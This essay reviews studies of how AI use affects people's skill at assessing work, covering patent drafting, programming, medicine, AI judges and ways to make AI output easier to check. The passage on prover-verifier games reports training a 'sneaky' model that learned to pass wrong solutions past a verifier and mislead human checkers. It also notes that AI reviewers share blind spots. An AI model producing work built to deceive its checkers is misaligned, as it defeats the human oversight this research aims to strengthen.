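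"No average gain" means that the juniors who used the tool reviewed, on average, about as well as those who spent the three months without it. This counts a little against the third premise, from which we would expect the juniors who drafted by hand to become the better reviewers.

### Seven junior lawyers

The juniors' result is weak evidence because only 24 juniors took part in the reviewing task, seven of them in the comparison group. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for groups that small at about 0.9 SD in either direction, so the trial might easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. For the 67 seniors, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 SD, slightly more than their measured gain, though statistical adjustments can narrow such margins. The contrast between seniors and juniors is therefore much less certain than the headlines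 suggest.

Autor's registered plan was more ambitious, allowing for up to 350 lawyers and having them review drafts in both rounds. An early review would have shown how well each lawyer reviewed at the start. Without it, two unusually good reviewers among seven could hide a gain. Dropout seems to have been a smaller problem, since 91 lawyers finished the whole trial and the share who finished was almost the same in both groups.

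Google also had an interest in the outcome. It supplied the tool, conducted the study, paid its direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors, as Lichtenberg reports. Google described the paper to Fortune as independent research that Autor did as part of a fellowship there. It is some reassurance that a company selling AI tools would not have chosen the finding about juniors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that three months is too short to establish effects on a career. By the trial's definition, it takes seven years to become a senior lawyer.

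### Whether reviewing AI drafts trained the seniors

Nobody taught the seniors to review, so if their gain is real, it may have come from the practice they got by using the tool. A lawyer who asks for a paragraph has to read it and decide what to change. The final task, correcting an application that an AI system wrote, would look familiar to a lawyer who had done that every day for three months. Polanyi's wine-tasters learned in much the same way, by tasting.

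They may instead have learned something narrower, such as which mistakes AI systems tend to make, or picked up habits from InFlow's comments on their own drafts. A second flawed application, written by a person, would have helped to separate these explanations. If the AI group had also done better on that one, it would have meant their judgement had probably improved in general.

Autor attributes the difference to only some lawyers having "foundational mental models" to build on. Suppose the tool writes that a handle "must" be attached to the cup. A senior lawyer deletes the word and gets practice at spotting faults, but a junior who doesn't know why the word matters leaves it in and doesn't get that practice. The wider spread of junior scores would make sense if some juniors questioned the tool's suggestions while others accepted them, but 17 people are too few to tell.

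On this account, AI drafts are good training material for anyone who can already see some of their faults. A beginner would also need somebody to point out the ones she missed, as the supervisor did when he circled the limit on liability in the flour contract. InFlow's comments may not have been a full substitute for this help.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

Beginners have done worse when the AI system handled the difficult part for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete short Python tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers knew Trio. Half of them could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

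*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, reports that the programmers who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, while those who had worked alone averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 SD, so a typical member of the AI group would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile in the other group.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which were the closest to assessment because they asked what was wrong with a piece of code and why. The programmers without AI probably did better on these because they had more practice fixing errors. They typically ran into three as they worked, while those with AI typically ran into one. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been chance. They didn't save more time partly because some of them spent a long time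 writing questions to the assistant.

Scores in the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked about code it had written, averaged 65% or more, close to the score of those who worked alone. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the assistant to fix problems, averaged less than 40%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more curious. Only a handful of people followed each pattern of use. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would have lasted once everyone had used Trio for a month.

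Riva and colleagues describe two larger experiments with similar results. In one, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. Access raised their practice grades by 48%, but once it ended they scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had never had it. In the other, 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes then solved fewer problems than people who had never had one, especially if they had asked it for answers rather than hints.

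They also gave up more often, which suggests that part of the drop was unrelated to skill. Ten minutes is probably too short a time to forget arithmetic, but someone who has just lost a convenient tool may be annoyed or not yet used to working alone.

### Consultants who borrowed a data scientist's skills

The programmers were at least working in their own trade. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues put BCG consultants in a position like Maya's, doing data science that the firm would normally give to a specialist. Most had no coding experience. Some received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, and the rest a similar session on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Each then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks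 so that GPT-4 could not complete them without human help.

The consultants who used ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher in coding than those without it, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Those who could already code a little matched professional data scientists in coding and statistics. Afterwards everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the technology to an exoskeleton, which helps people lift more only while they are wearing it.

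The comparison is apt, but three hours of anything was unlikely to teach much data science. The other group struggled for the same three hours and does not seem to have learned more. The comparison is also less reliable because only 487 of the nearly 1,000 consultants who enrolled submitted work.

In the same experiment, the consultants guessed which problems ChatGPT could solve, both before and after the tasks. By the end, those who had used it guessed worse than those who had not, and were more overconfident about what it could do. They had spent three hours watching it succeed with their help, and perhaps credited it with their own contribution. A person who supervises an AI system needs to know when to distrust it, and using ChatGPT seems to have made the consultants worse at that.

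### When AI does some of the looking

In colonoscopy, doctors use AI for assessment itself. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system analyses the same video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

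The doctors were experienced, so if AI caused the fall, it weakened a skill they already had. A doctor who expects AI to draw a box around anything suspicious may search the screen less actively, and may carry that habit into examinations without AI.

But as Riva and colleagues note, the study's design cannot establish that AI was the cause. The two periods involved different patients. The centres also became busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first, and doctors find less when they are hurried. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined *with* AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. The study cannot show whether the doctors' own searching had declined by more than the AI could make up for or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The warning is still worth taking seriously, because a missed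 adenoma can become cancer and the doctor who missed it may never find out.

### People who learned more with AI

Several experiments found the opposite, and they are no weaker as a group. Benjamin Lira and colleagues first asked people to predict the effect of practising cover letters with an AI tool, and most expected it to teach less than working alone. When the researchers ran the experiment in *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), people who had practised with the tool improved more on a later test without it, even though they had spent less time practising and typed less.

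The tool seems to have helped people by showing them a good letter. In a further experiment, people who read an AI-written example but could not edit it improved about as much as those who practised with the tool, and the benefit was still there a day later. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn to write and design by looking at finished work. A cover letter is short, and readers can see most of what makes one better than another, such as getting to the point sooner. It would be harder to see from reading a better contract why it caps the seller's liability at £1 million.

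Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues ran a randomised trial in which law students synthesised legal materials, applied the rules to a problem and revised their analysis. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with Schwarcz, reports that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it, which surprised the researchers. The interview also discusses the risks of using AI to revise.

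When a student uses AI probably matters. If she begins with a clear statement of the rules, she can concentrate on applying them, which is her own work. If she uses AI at the end, it may smooth over reasoning she has not finished. However, any advantage from starting with the rules may be partly knowledge of one area of law, which she might not carry over to the next.

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes tested undergraduates with ordinary AI tools not adapted for teaching. Riva and colleagues report that access raised the students' unaided test scores by 0.27 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and that the gain lasted at least a week. By then, students who had asked AI to explain concepts were further ahead than those who had asked it to write for them.

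When a software company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages, the 5,172 agents in the study resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations and suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. When it went down, the agents kept part of their improvement. They had apparently learned some of what the best agents did by seeing it suggested hundreds of times and getting a customer's reaction within seconds.

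### What separates the two sets of results

The studies differ in their subjects, tools and length, but what the AI did explains much of the pattern in their results. When people learned less, AI had usually done the same work they were later tested on, whereas when they learned more, it had usually given them something to work with, such as an example or an explanation, and they did the rest.

| Study | What AI supplied | Later test without AI | Compared with people who had no AI |
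|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code, and fixes for errors | Questions on the library, including debugging | Worse |
| Wiles and colleagues | Help with coding and analysis | Technical questions | No better |
| Lira and colleagues | An improved letter | Writing | Better |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Help in synthesising the law | Later legal tasks | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or text, as the student chose | Test of the subject | Better |
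| Autor and colleagues, seniors | Text and comments | Reviewing a flawed application | Better |
| Autor and colleagues, juniors | Text and comments | Reviewing a flawed application | About the same |

The explanation also fits results within some of the studies. The programmers and undergraduates who asked for explanations learned more than those who asked for finished work. They chose which to ask for, so this is weak evidence on its own. The high school experiment is better evidence because it also included a second tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and most of the harm disappeared with that tutor.

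It does not fit all the evidence. The cover-letter writers saw a complete answer and still learned from it. Perhaps they compared it with what they would have written, as the junior lawyer compared her £60,000 limit with her supervisor's question about metal in the flour. In the patent trial, people with the same tool and tasks seem to have got different things out of it depending on what they already knew. A reader can learn from finished work by noticing how it differs from her own idea of it, but if she has no such idea, she has nothing to compare it with and can learn from it only if its strengths are obvious.

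The positive results are also weaker evidence about assessment than they first appear. Lira and colleagues tested whether people could write a better letter, but didn't test whether they could spot a bad one. The undergraduates answered questions about a subject they had just studied. Of the studies in which people did better after using AI, only the patent trial involved finding faults in somebody else's work, and only the senior lawyers improved in that trial. Among beginners, the debugging quiz comes closest to testing assessment, and AI users did badly on it. Nobody has yet followed beginners for a year or two and then asked them to review work with known flaws, which is the experiment that matters most for the third premise.

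### Whether a reviewer needs to have drafted

These experiments are too short to settle the worry that junior staff who leave the drafting to AI may never learn what a document should contain. The worry is based on the idea that reviewers learn this from years of drafting and being corrected, which the respondents to Autor in Issues in Science and Technology call "productive struggle".

Professional rules do little to prevent this. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, points out that the rules on lawyers' responsibility assume the profession will keep producing experts. The US Patent and Trademark Office's 2024 guidance makes a patent lawyer who files an AI-written application as responsible for its accuracy as if she had written it, but requiring her to check the application doesn't give her the ability to do so.

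The shortage will also be hard to notice while it develops. Cline cites a trial in which law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, and the weakest students' work improved the most. That is good for their clients, but it means supervisors can no longer use muddled drafts to identify which students need help.

The argument is weaker in one respect than its supporters tend to assume, because it depends on drafting being the only or main way to acquire a reviewer's knowledge. Collins learned to follow arguments about detectors he could not have built, and a junior might likewise learn by reviewing AI drafts if somebody told her what she had missed. The argument should therefore be that reviewing depends on practice with feedback, and that drafting used to supply both.

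Someone able to assess an AI's work still has to form her own opinion before accepting the AI's. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could suspend judgement when they were unsure. They did so 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically, although the experimenters had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate, but it stayed far below the rate without AI. The experimenters concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to.

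*The Capability Transfer* accepts this for people who already have the capacity, but focuses on those who start their careers with the tool. In its two-generation model, expertise comes only from unaided practice on work that the tool cannot do. If the tool's advice is usually right, it makes sense for a junior to follow it each time, but always doing so leaves her with no practice. This conclusion follows from the assumption that people learn only from unaided work, which the seniors in the patent trial and the customer-support agents seem to contradict. Riva and colleagues mention a related model in which accurate AI recommendations reduce people's efforts to learn until the general knowledge they share begins to decline. They call this a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organisation.

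### Who pays for a junior's mistakes

Even if juniors could learn to review well in an office full of AI, somebody would still have to pay for the supervisor's time. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analyse this problem in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). In their account, an apprentice cannot afford to buy an expert's knowledge, so in exchange for it she does simple work that the expert can sell. AI now does much of that simple work.

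An example with invented figures shows how the bargain can fail. A firm pays a junior lawyer £40,000 a year and spends £30,000 worth of a supervisor's time on her. Clients pay £75,000 for her drafts, so the firm makes £5,000 a year while she learns. Once AI can produce such drafts in minutes, clients will pay only £25,000 for hers. The firm then loses £45,000 a year on her, and would still lose £5,000 if she worked for nothing.

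The training may still be worthwhile. If it takes three years and adds £400,000 to the value of her work over the rest of her career, the gain is far more than the £135,000 the firm would lose. But the firm can't collect the difference, because once she is trained she can take her knowledge to a rival that spent nothing on her. She would willingly promise to repay the cost later, but she has no savings to pledge and no court will make her stay in the job. So nobody trains her, even though doing so could have made everyone better off.

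AI can also make the bargain more attractive. If it makes a half-trained lawyer much more productive, the firm can recover its costs in her fourth and fifth years, when her work is worth more than her salary. Garicano and Rayo therefore do not predict that apprenticeship must collapse. The outcome depends on whether AI adds more to the value of skilled people than it takes away from the value of beginners. It also depends on their main assumptions, which are that the knowledge has to come from an expert, that beginners cannot pay for it in money, and that they are free to leave. Beginners' inability to pay matters less in medicine, because in many countries the state or an insurer pays for much of a young doctor's training. And if AI systems could teach the tacit part of the job, the knowledge would no longer have to come from an expert.

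In the patent trial, juniors gained the most from AI in drafting, so a junior with AI can produce work worth selling. But clients may not need a junior for this work. At a conference, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. If a senior can get a good draft directly from AI, the junior has less to offer in exchange for being taught.

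*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), by Enrique Ide, models the same problem across generations. Beginners pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts, and later pass it on to other beginners. An expert who automates a beginner's tasks saves money immediately. She has no reason to count the loss to people who would have learned from that beginner twenty years later, and they can't pay her to hire him. Ide shows that a competitive market will therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for society, so that output rises at first and then grows more slowly.

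Ide roughly estimates that AI could reduce the annual growth of US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points in the long run. Over thirty years, the lower figure would leave output per person about 1.5% below where it would otherwise have been, and the higher figure about 10% below. These estimates depend on how much entry-level work AI takes over. They also assume that people learn tacit knowledge mainly by working with experts on the tasks that firms are automating. Ide considers AI assistants as a partial remedy, since they can help people who never learned the skill, but they also give beginners less reason to learn it.

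### Fewer junior jobs, and freelancers who check

Some employment figures are consistent with these models. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the largest US payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Interest rates also rose sharply in those years and a hiring boom in technology ended, and economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

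More recent figures are just as hard to interpret. *The Capability Transfer* cites counts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which AI was the leading reason US employers gave for job cuts in each of the five months to July 2026. Employers had attributed 116,175 cuts to it since January. Over the same period, total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025 and announced hiring was 37% higher. A company may also cite AI when the real reason is poor sales. None of these figures measures how well firms teach graduates to judge work, which could improve or worsen regardless of how many they hire.

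Freelance translators reached this point before most other professionals. For years, agencies have sent many of them machine translations to correct, a job known as *post-editing*, instead of texts to translate. Their work has shifted from producing translations to checking them. In an early 2024 survey of members of the UK's Society of Authors, more than a third of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI.

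Validating a draft is a different job from producing one. In *Post-editese* (2019), Antonio Toral compared machine translations that people had corrected with translations that people had written from scratch. The corrected translations were simpler and more uniform, and they followed the wording of the original language more closely. The translators had fixed what was wrong but left much that they would never have written themselves. Machine translation has improved enormously since, so translators have less to correct, but they also have fewer prompts to stop and think of something better.

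Most of today's post-editors learned to translate first. The next ones may not, and those who freelance will have no supervisor to tell them what they missed. Under ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, someone without a degree can qualify through five years of full-time professional experience in either translation or post-editing. A person can therefore qualify without ever having worked as a translator. This rule is sensible if people learn to review translations by reviewing them, but not if five years of post-editing mostly teaches them to accept what the machine produces.

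## Whether AI can do the assessing, or make its work easier to assess

If a second AI system could find whatever a post-editor missed, it would matter less that she had never learned to translate. AI systems have taken over many tasks that people once thought were safe from them, and assessing work may be next. If so, professions have little reason to spend money on preserving human judgement. Two tests from 2026 give opposite impressions of how close AI systems are to assessing work well. Both concern research taste, a researcher's sense of which ideas and experiments are worth her time.

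### Choosing experiments and choosing proposals

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight problems of the kind that AI developers work on, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. The model under test described an experiment without writing any code, a separate AI agent carried it out and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

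The score compares computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems, but even a score of 1.15 would beat the best expert.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for research that nobody has carried out. An AI system wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently scored one at least two points higher than the other. The model has to pick the one that researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the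 time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. None of the other leading models did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on TASTE but was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the TasteVal problems, so the tests' results don't differ only because they used different models.

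### Measured results and experts' opinions

TasteVal scores a solution on whether it works, whereas TASTE counts a choice as right if it matches a researcher's opinion, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Those opinions were also unreliable at first. Baig and colleagues report that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and with only confident judgements counted, and it rose further when only pairs with a wide gap in scores were kept. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

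In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the people could discuss and revise their judgements, while the models could not. The person who replied conceded this but argued that letting a model reason for longer was a fairer equivalent. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

The models' disagreements with the researchers do not look like better judgement, though. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to each by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18, where guessing would have got nine. In those 18 pairs, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that.

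TasteVal has a weakness in the other direction, because it normally provides a score and most professional work doesn't come with one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts, who always had the score, would probably have done worse without it too. The best experts also measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. But in the transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out whether an improvement was luck.

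Other recent studies show a similar division. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop ways to reduce faults such as deception in other models. Measured on public benchmarks, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers given up to eight hours each. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with recent human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The ratings of expected success are also expert opinion, but a reader who judged the proposals by their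 presentation would have underestimated the gap.

### An AI judge of patent drafts

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with a patent attorney on 22 drafts. Both scored five qualities from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged five AI scores for each quality.

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney's scores | AI's average score minus the attorney's |
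|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Description of the invention | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to an examiner's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |

The AI judge was good at telling which drafts had better figures, though it scored the figures far too generously. On the strength of the claims, which "red clay" had weakened, its scores had almost no correlation with the attorney's. But the two scores usually differed by less than half a point, which suggests that both gave nearly every draft about the same mark. With so little variation, even a good judge could have a low correlation. The study therefore leaves open whether AI can assess claims, but its skill with figures is no evidence that it can. The study also relied on one attorney, and even the specialist graders in Autor's trial agreed with each other only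 moderately.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also gave the AI judge's comments to the AI system that wrote the drafts. Over four rounds of revision, the average score of one version of that system rose from 5.43 to 6.71. When that version was simply told to improve its drafts, its average reached 6.33. The AI judge gave all these scores, so an attorney might not have noticed any improvement.

The wording of a request can also change how strict an AI reviewer is. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, identified only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound, and approved every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Anyone deciding which set of verdicts to believe needs some proposals whose quality they already know.

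### Errors that two systems share

An AI system's accuracy in checking people's work is a poor guide to how well it will check a similar system, because both systems may tend to overlook the same flaws. Suppose one system drafts 1,000 contracts and leaves a serious flaw in 50 of them. A second system catches 80% of such flaws in contracts written by people. If it does as well on the AI drafts, ten flawed contracts get through. If it catches only 30%, 35 get through.

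Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, because the same cases were hard for many of the programmers.

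Language models have more in common than programmers do, because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, they would match about a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

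Two AI systems can also lack the same facts. The flour contract didn't include the cost of a recall, so any number of AI reviewers could approve the £60,000 limit unless one of them asked what a recall would cost. Human supervisors also share blind spots with their juniors, but this one knew he needed to ask.

A second system is still often worth using. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Raters preferred its criticisms of naturally occurring errors to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported faults that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. A firm can test such a reviewer by planting flaws in its own documents and counting how many the reviewer catches. But the firm still needs somebody with the professional judgement to choose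 realistic flaws.

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the results. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, and combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI. If an AI system becomes better than people at assessing some kind of work, a person who overrules it without good reason will make the results worse.

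### Showing a reviewer where to look

An AI system can also help a person to assess its work herself. Suppose the system that drafted the flour contract had added a note:

> I limited the mill's liability to twelve months' payments because the template does. I don't know what a product recall would cost your client, and I have not checked the mill's insurance. If a recall could cost more than £60,000, this limit may be too low.

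The junior lawyer would have known which clause mattered and whom to phone. The note gives its source, states what the system did not check and presents the decisive choice as a question somebody can answer. A two-page explanation of every clause would have been less useful, because the reader would have had to search it for the important sentence.

More explanation can even do harm. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a decision-maker only as far as it lets her verify the answer. A page number in a contract does this if she opens the page and understands it. But the doctors who used CORA looked at its sources and still accepted some of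 its wrong answers.

Statements of uncertainty have done better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Such phrases help a reviewer find errors only if wrong statements are more likely to carry them than correct ones. If a system makes 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain, including eight of the wrong ones, she can find those eight by checking only the marked statements. If it marks all 100, the marks don't help her choose which to check.

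### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks the model to be open about its confidence and reasoning. Claude should work as a conscientious professional would, which includes doing careful work even if nobody will check it and being honest about what it did and didn't do. Anthropic adds that Claude works so fast, and in some respects so skilfully, that it may need to take active steps so that people can oversee its work. When stopping for an answer would delay a long task considerably, Claude should look for ways to ask a person, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

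In the December 2025 edition of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and state the assumptions it makes.

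A model that followed either document would probably have written something like the note about the mill. But the documents only describe how the companies want their models to behave, so users still need evidence that they behave that way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for a model released in 2026, Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user before consequential decisions. This is the company's description of its own product, and it doesn't explain how the model recognises that a decision is consequential, which was the difficult part in the flour contract.

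The constitution also covers dependence on AI. Anthropic accepts that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to program, and asks Claude to consider whether people would, on reflection, approve of relying on it. This is hard to apply to a junior lawyer who may want only to finish the draft by six, while her firm wants her to become a supervisor in ten years. Claude may have no information about either goal.

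### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for right answers, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

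They then trained three kinds of model in turn. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger, "helpful" model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeated. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, although no person took part in the training.

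The people also became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions, so the same procedure produced a model that was better at misleading them. The helpful model was less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers, and the researchers called this gap the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by having one model find the answer and another learn to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker system can check.

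Both methods were developed on problems with known answers, which the verifier needs for its training. Nobody has a large collection of contracts indisputably labelled as sound or unsound. If lawyers supplied the labels, the verifier would also learn to miss the errors they missed. A model trained to score well with that verifier could then produce contracts that were easy to follow but wrong in ways those lawyers would miss.

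### Tutors that give hints

Work that is easy to check may still give a reviewer too little practice. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested one remedy in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), the experiment in which high-school students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17% lower in an unaided exam than students who practised without AI. Other students used a version that gave hints and was told not to reveal the full answer. It raised their practice grades by 127%, compared with 48% for the ordinary chatbot, and they did about as well in the exam as the students without AI.

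The much better practice grades therefore did not lead to better exam results. The hints may not be the only reason the second chatbot avoided the harm, because teachers had also given it correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas the ordinary one often gave wrong answers. Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think it had harmed their learning, and those with the hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

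### Answering before the machine does

A professional with a deadline is unlikely to want hints, but she can form her own opinion before she sees the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap one ingredient for another to reduce the carbohydrates. Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but did not eliminate it. They most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

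Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They took no longer. Deciding first therefore seems to make people more attached to their own answers, which helps only when those answers are better than the AI's. It isn't complete protection either, since the doctors who used CORA had also answered alone first.

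As Riva and colleagues point out, studies like these measure how people rely on AI, not whether their own abilities grow. Answering first plausibly also helps people learn, because it gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. How much time it takes depends on the work. A radiologist can note a provisional diagnosis in seconds, but a lawyer who spends two hours drafting her own version of every contract loses most of the time that AI saves. She could instead do this for one contract in ten, which would take ten hours over 50 contracts and would also show her firm how well she can draft without AI.

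### Students who say they check

People who use AI regularly might learn to assess its work without any of these measures. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, analysed questionnaires from 313 university students in China and interviewed 18 of them. The interviewees said they now made more specific requests, chose checks to suit the task and used AI more selectively, although some admitted to skipping the reasoning. Students found it harder to improve at evaluating AI output than at other AI skills. These findings are all self-reported, and the researchers did not test whether students could find an error.

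Chat records suggest that students do little checking in the conversation itself. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) cites an analysis of 16,851 exchanges between students on a university course and ChatGPT. Students explicitly verified the output in about 4% of the exchanges and corrected it in about 2.5%. They may have checked more answers in a textbook or by running code, which the records would not show.

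Apartsin and Aperstein propose to teach and grade students' ability to judge AI output separately from their ability to write requests or ask for corrections. Their platform gives students flawed AI work and scores how well they find the faults, though so far they have tested it only on simulated students. They expect the ability to judge work to transfer between subjects less readily than the ability to define a task, because judging depends on knowing the subject. If they are right, an inventor who takes a general course in using AI could learn to ask for a better patent claim and still be unable to recognise one.
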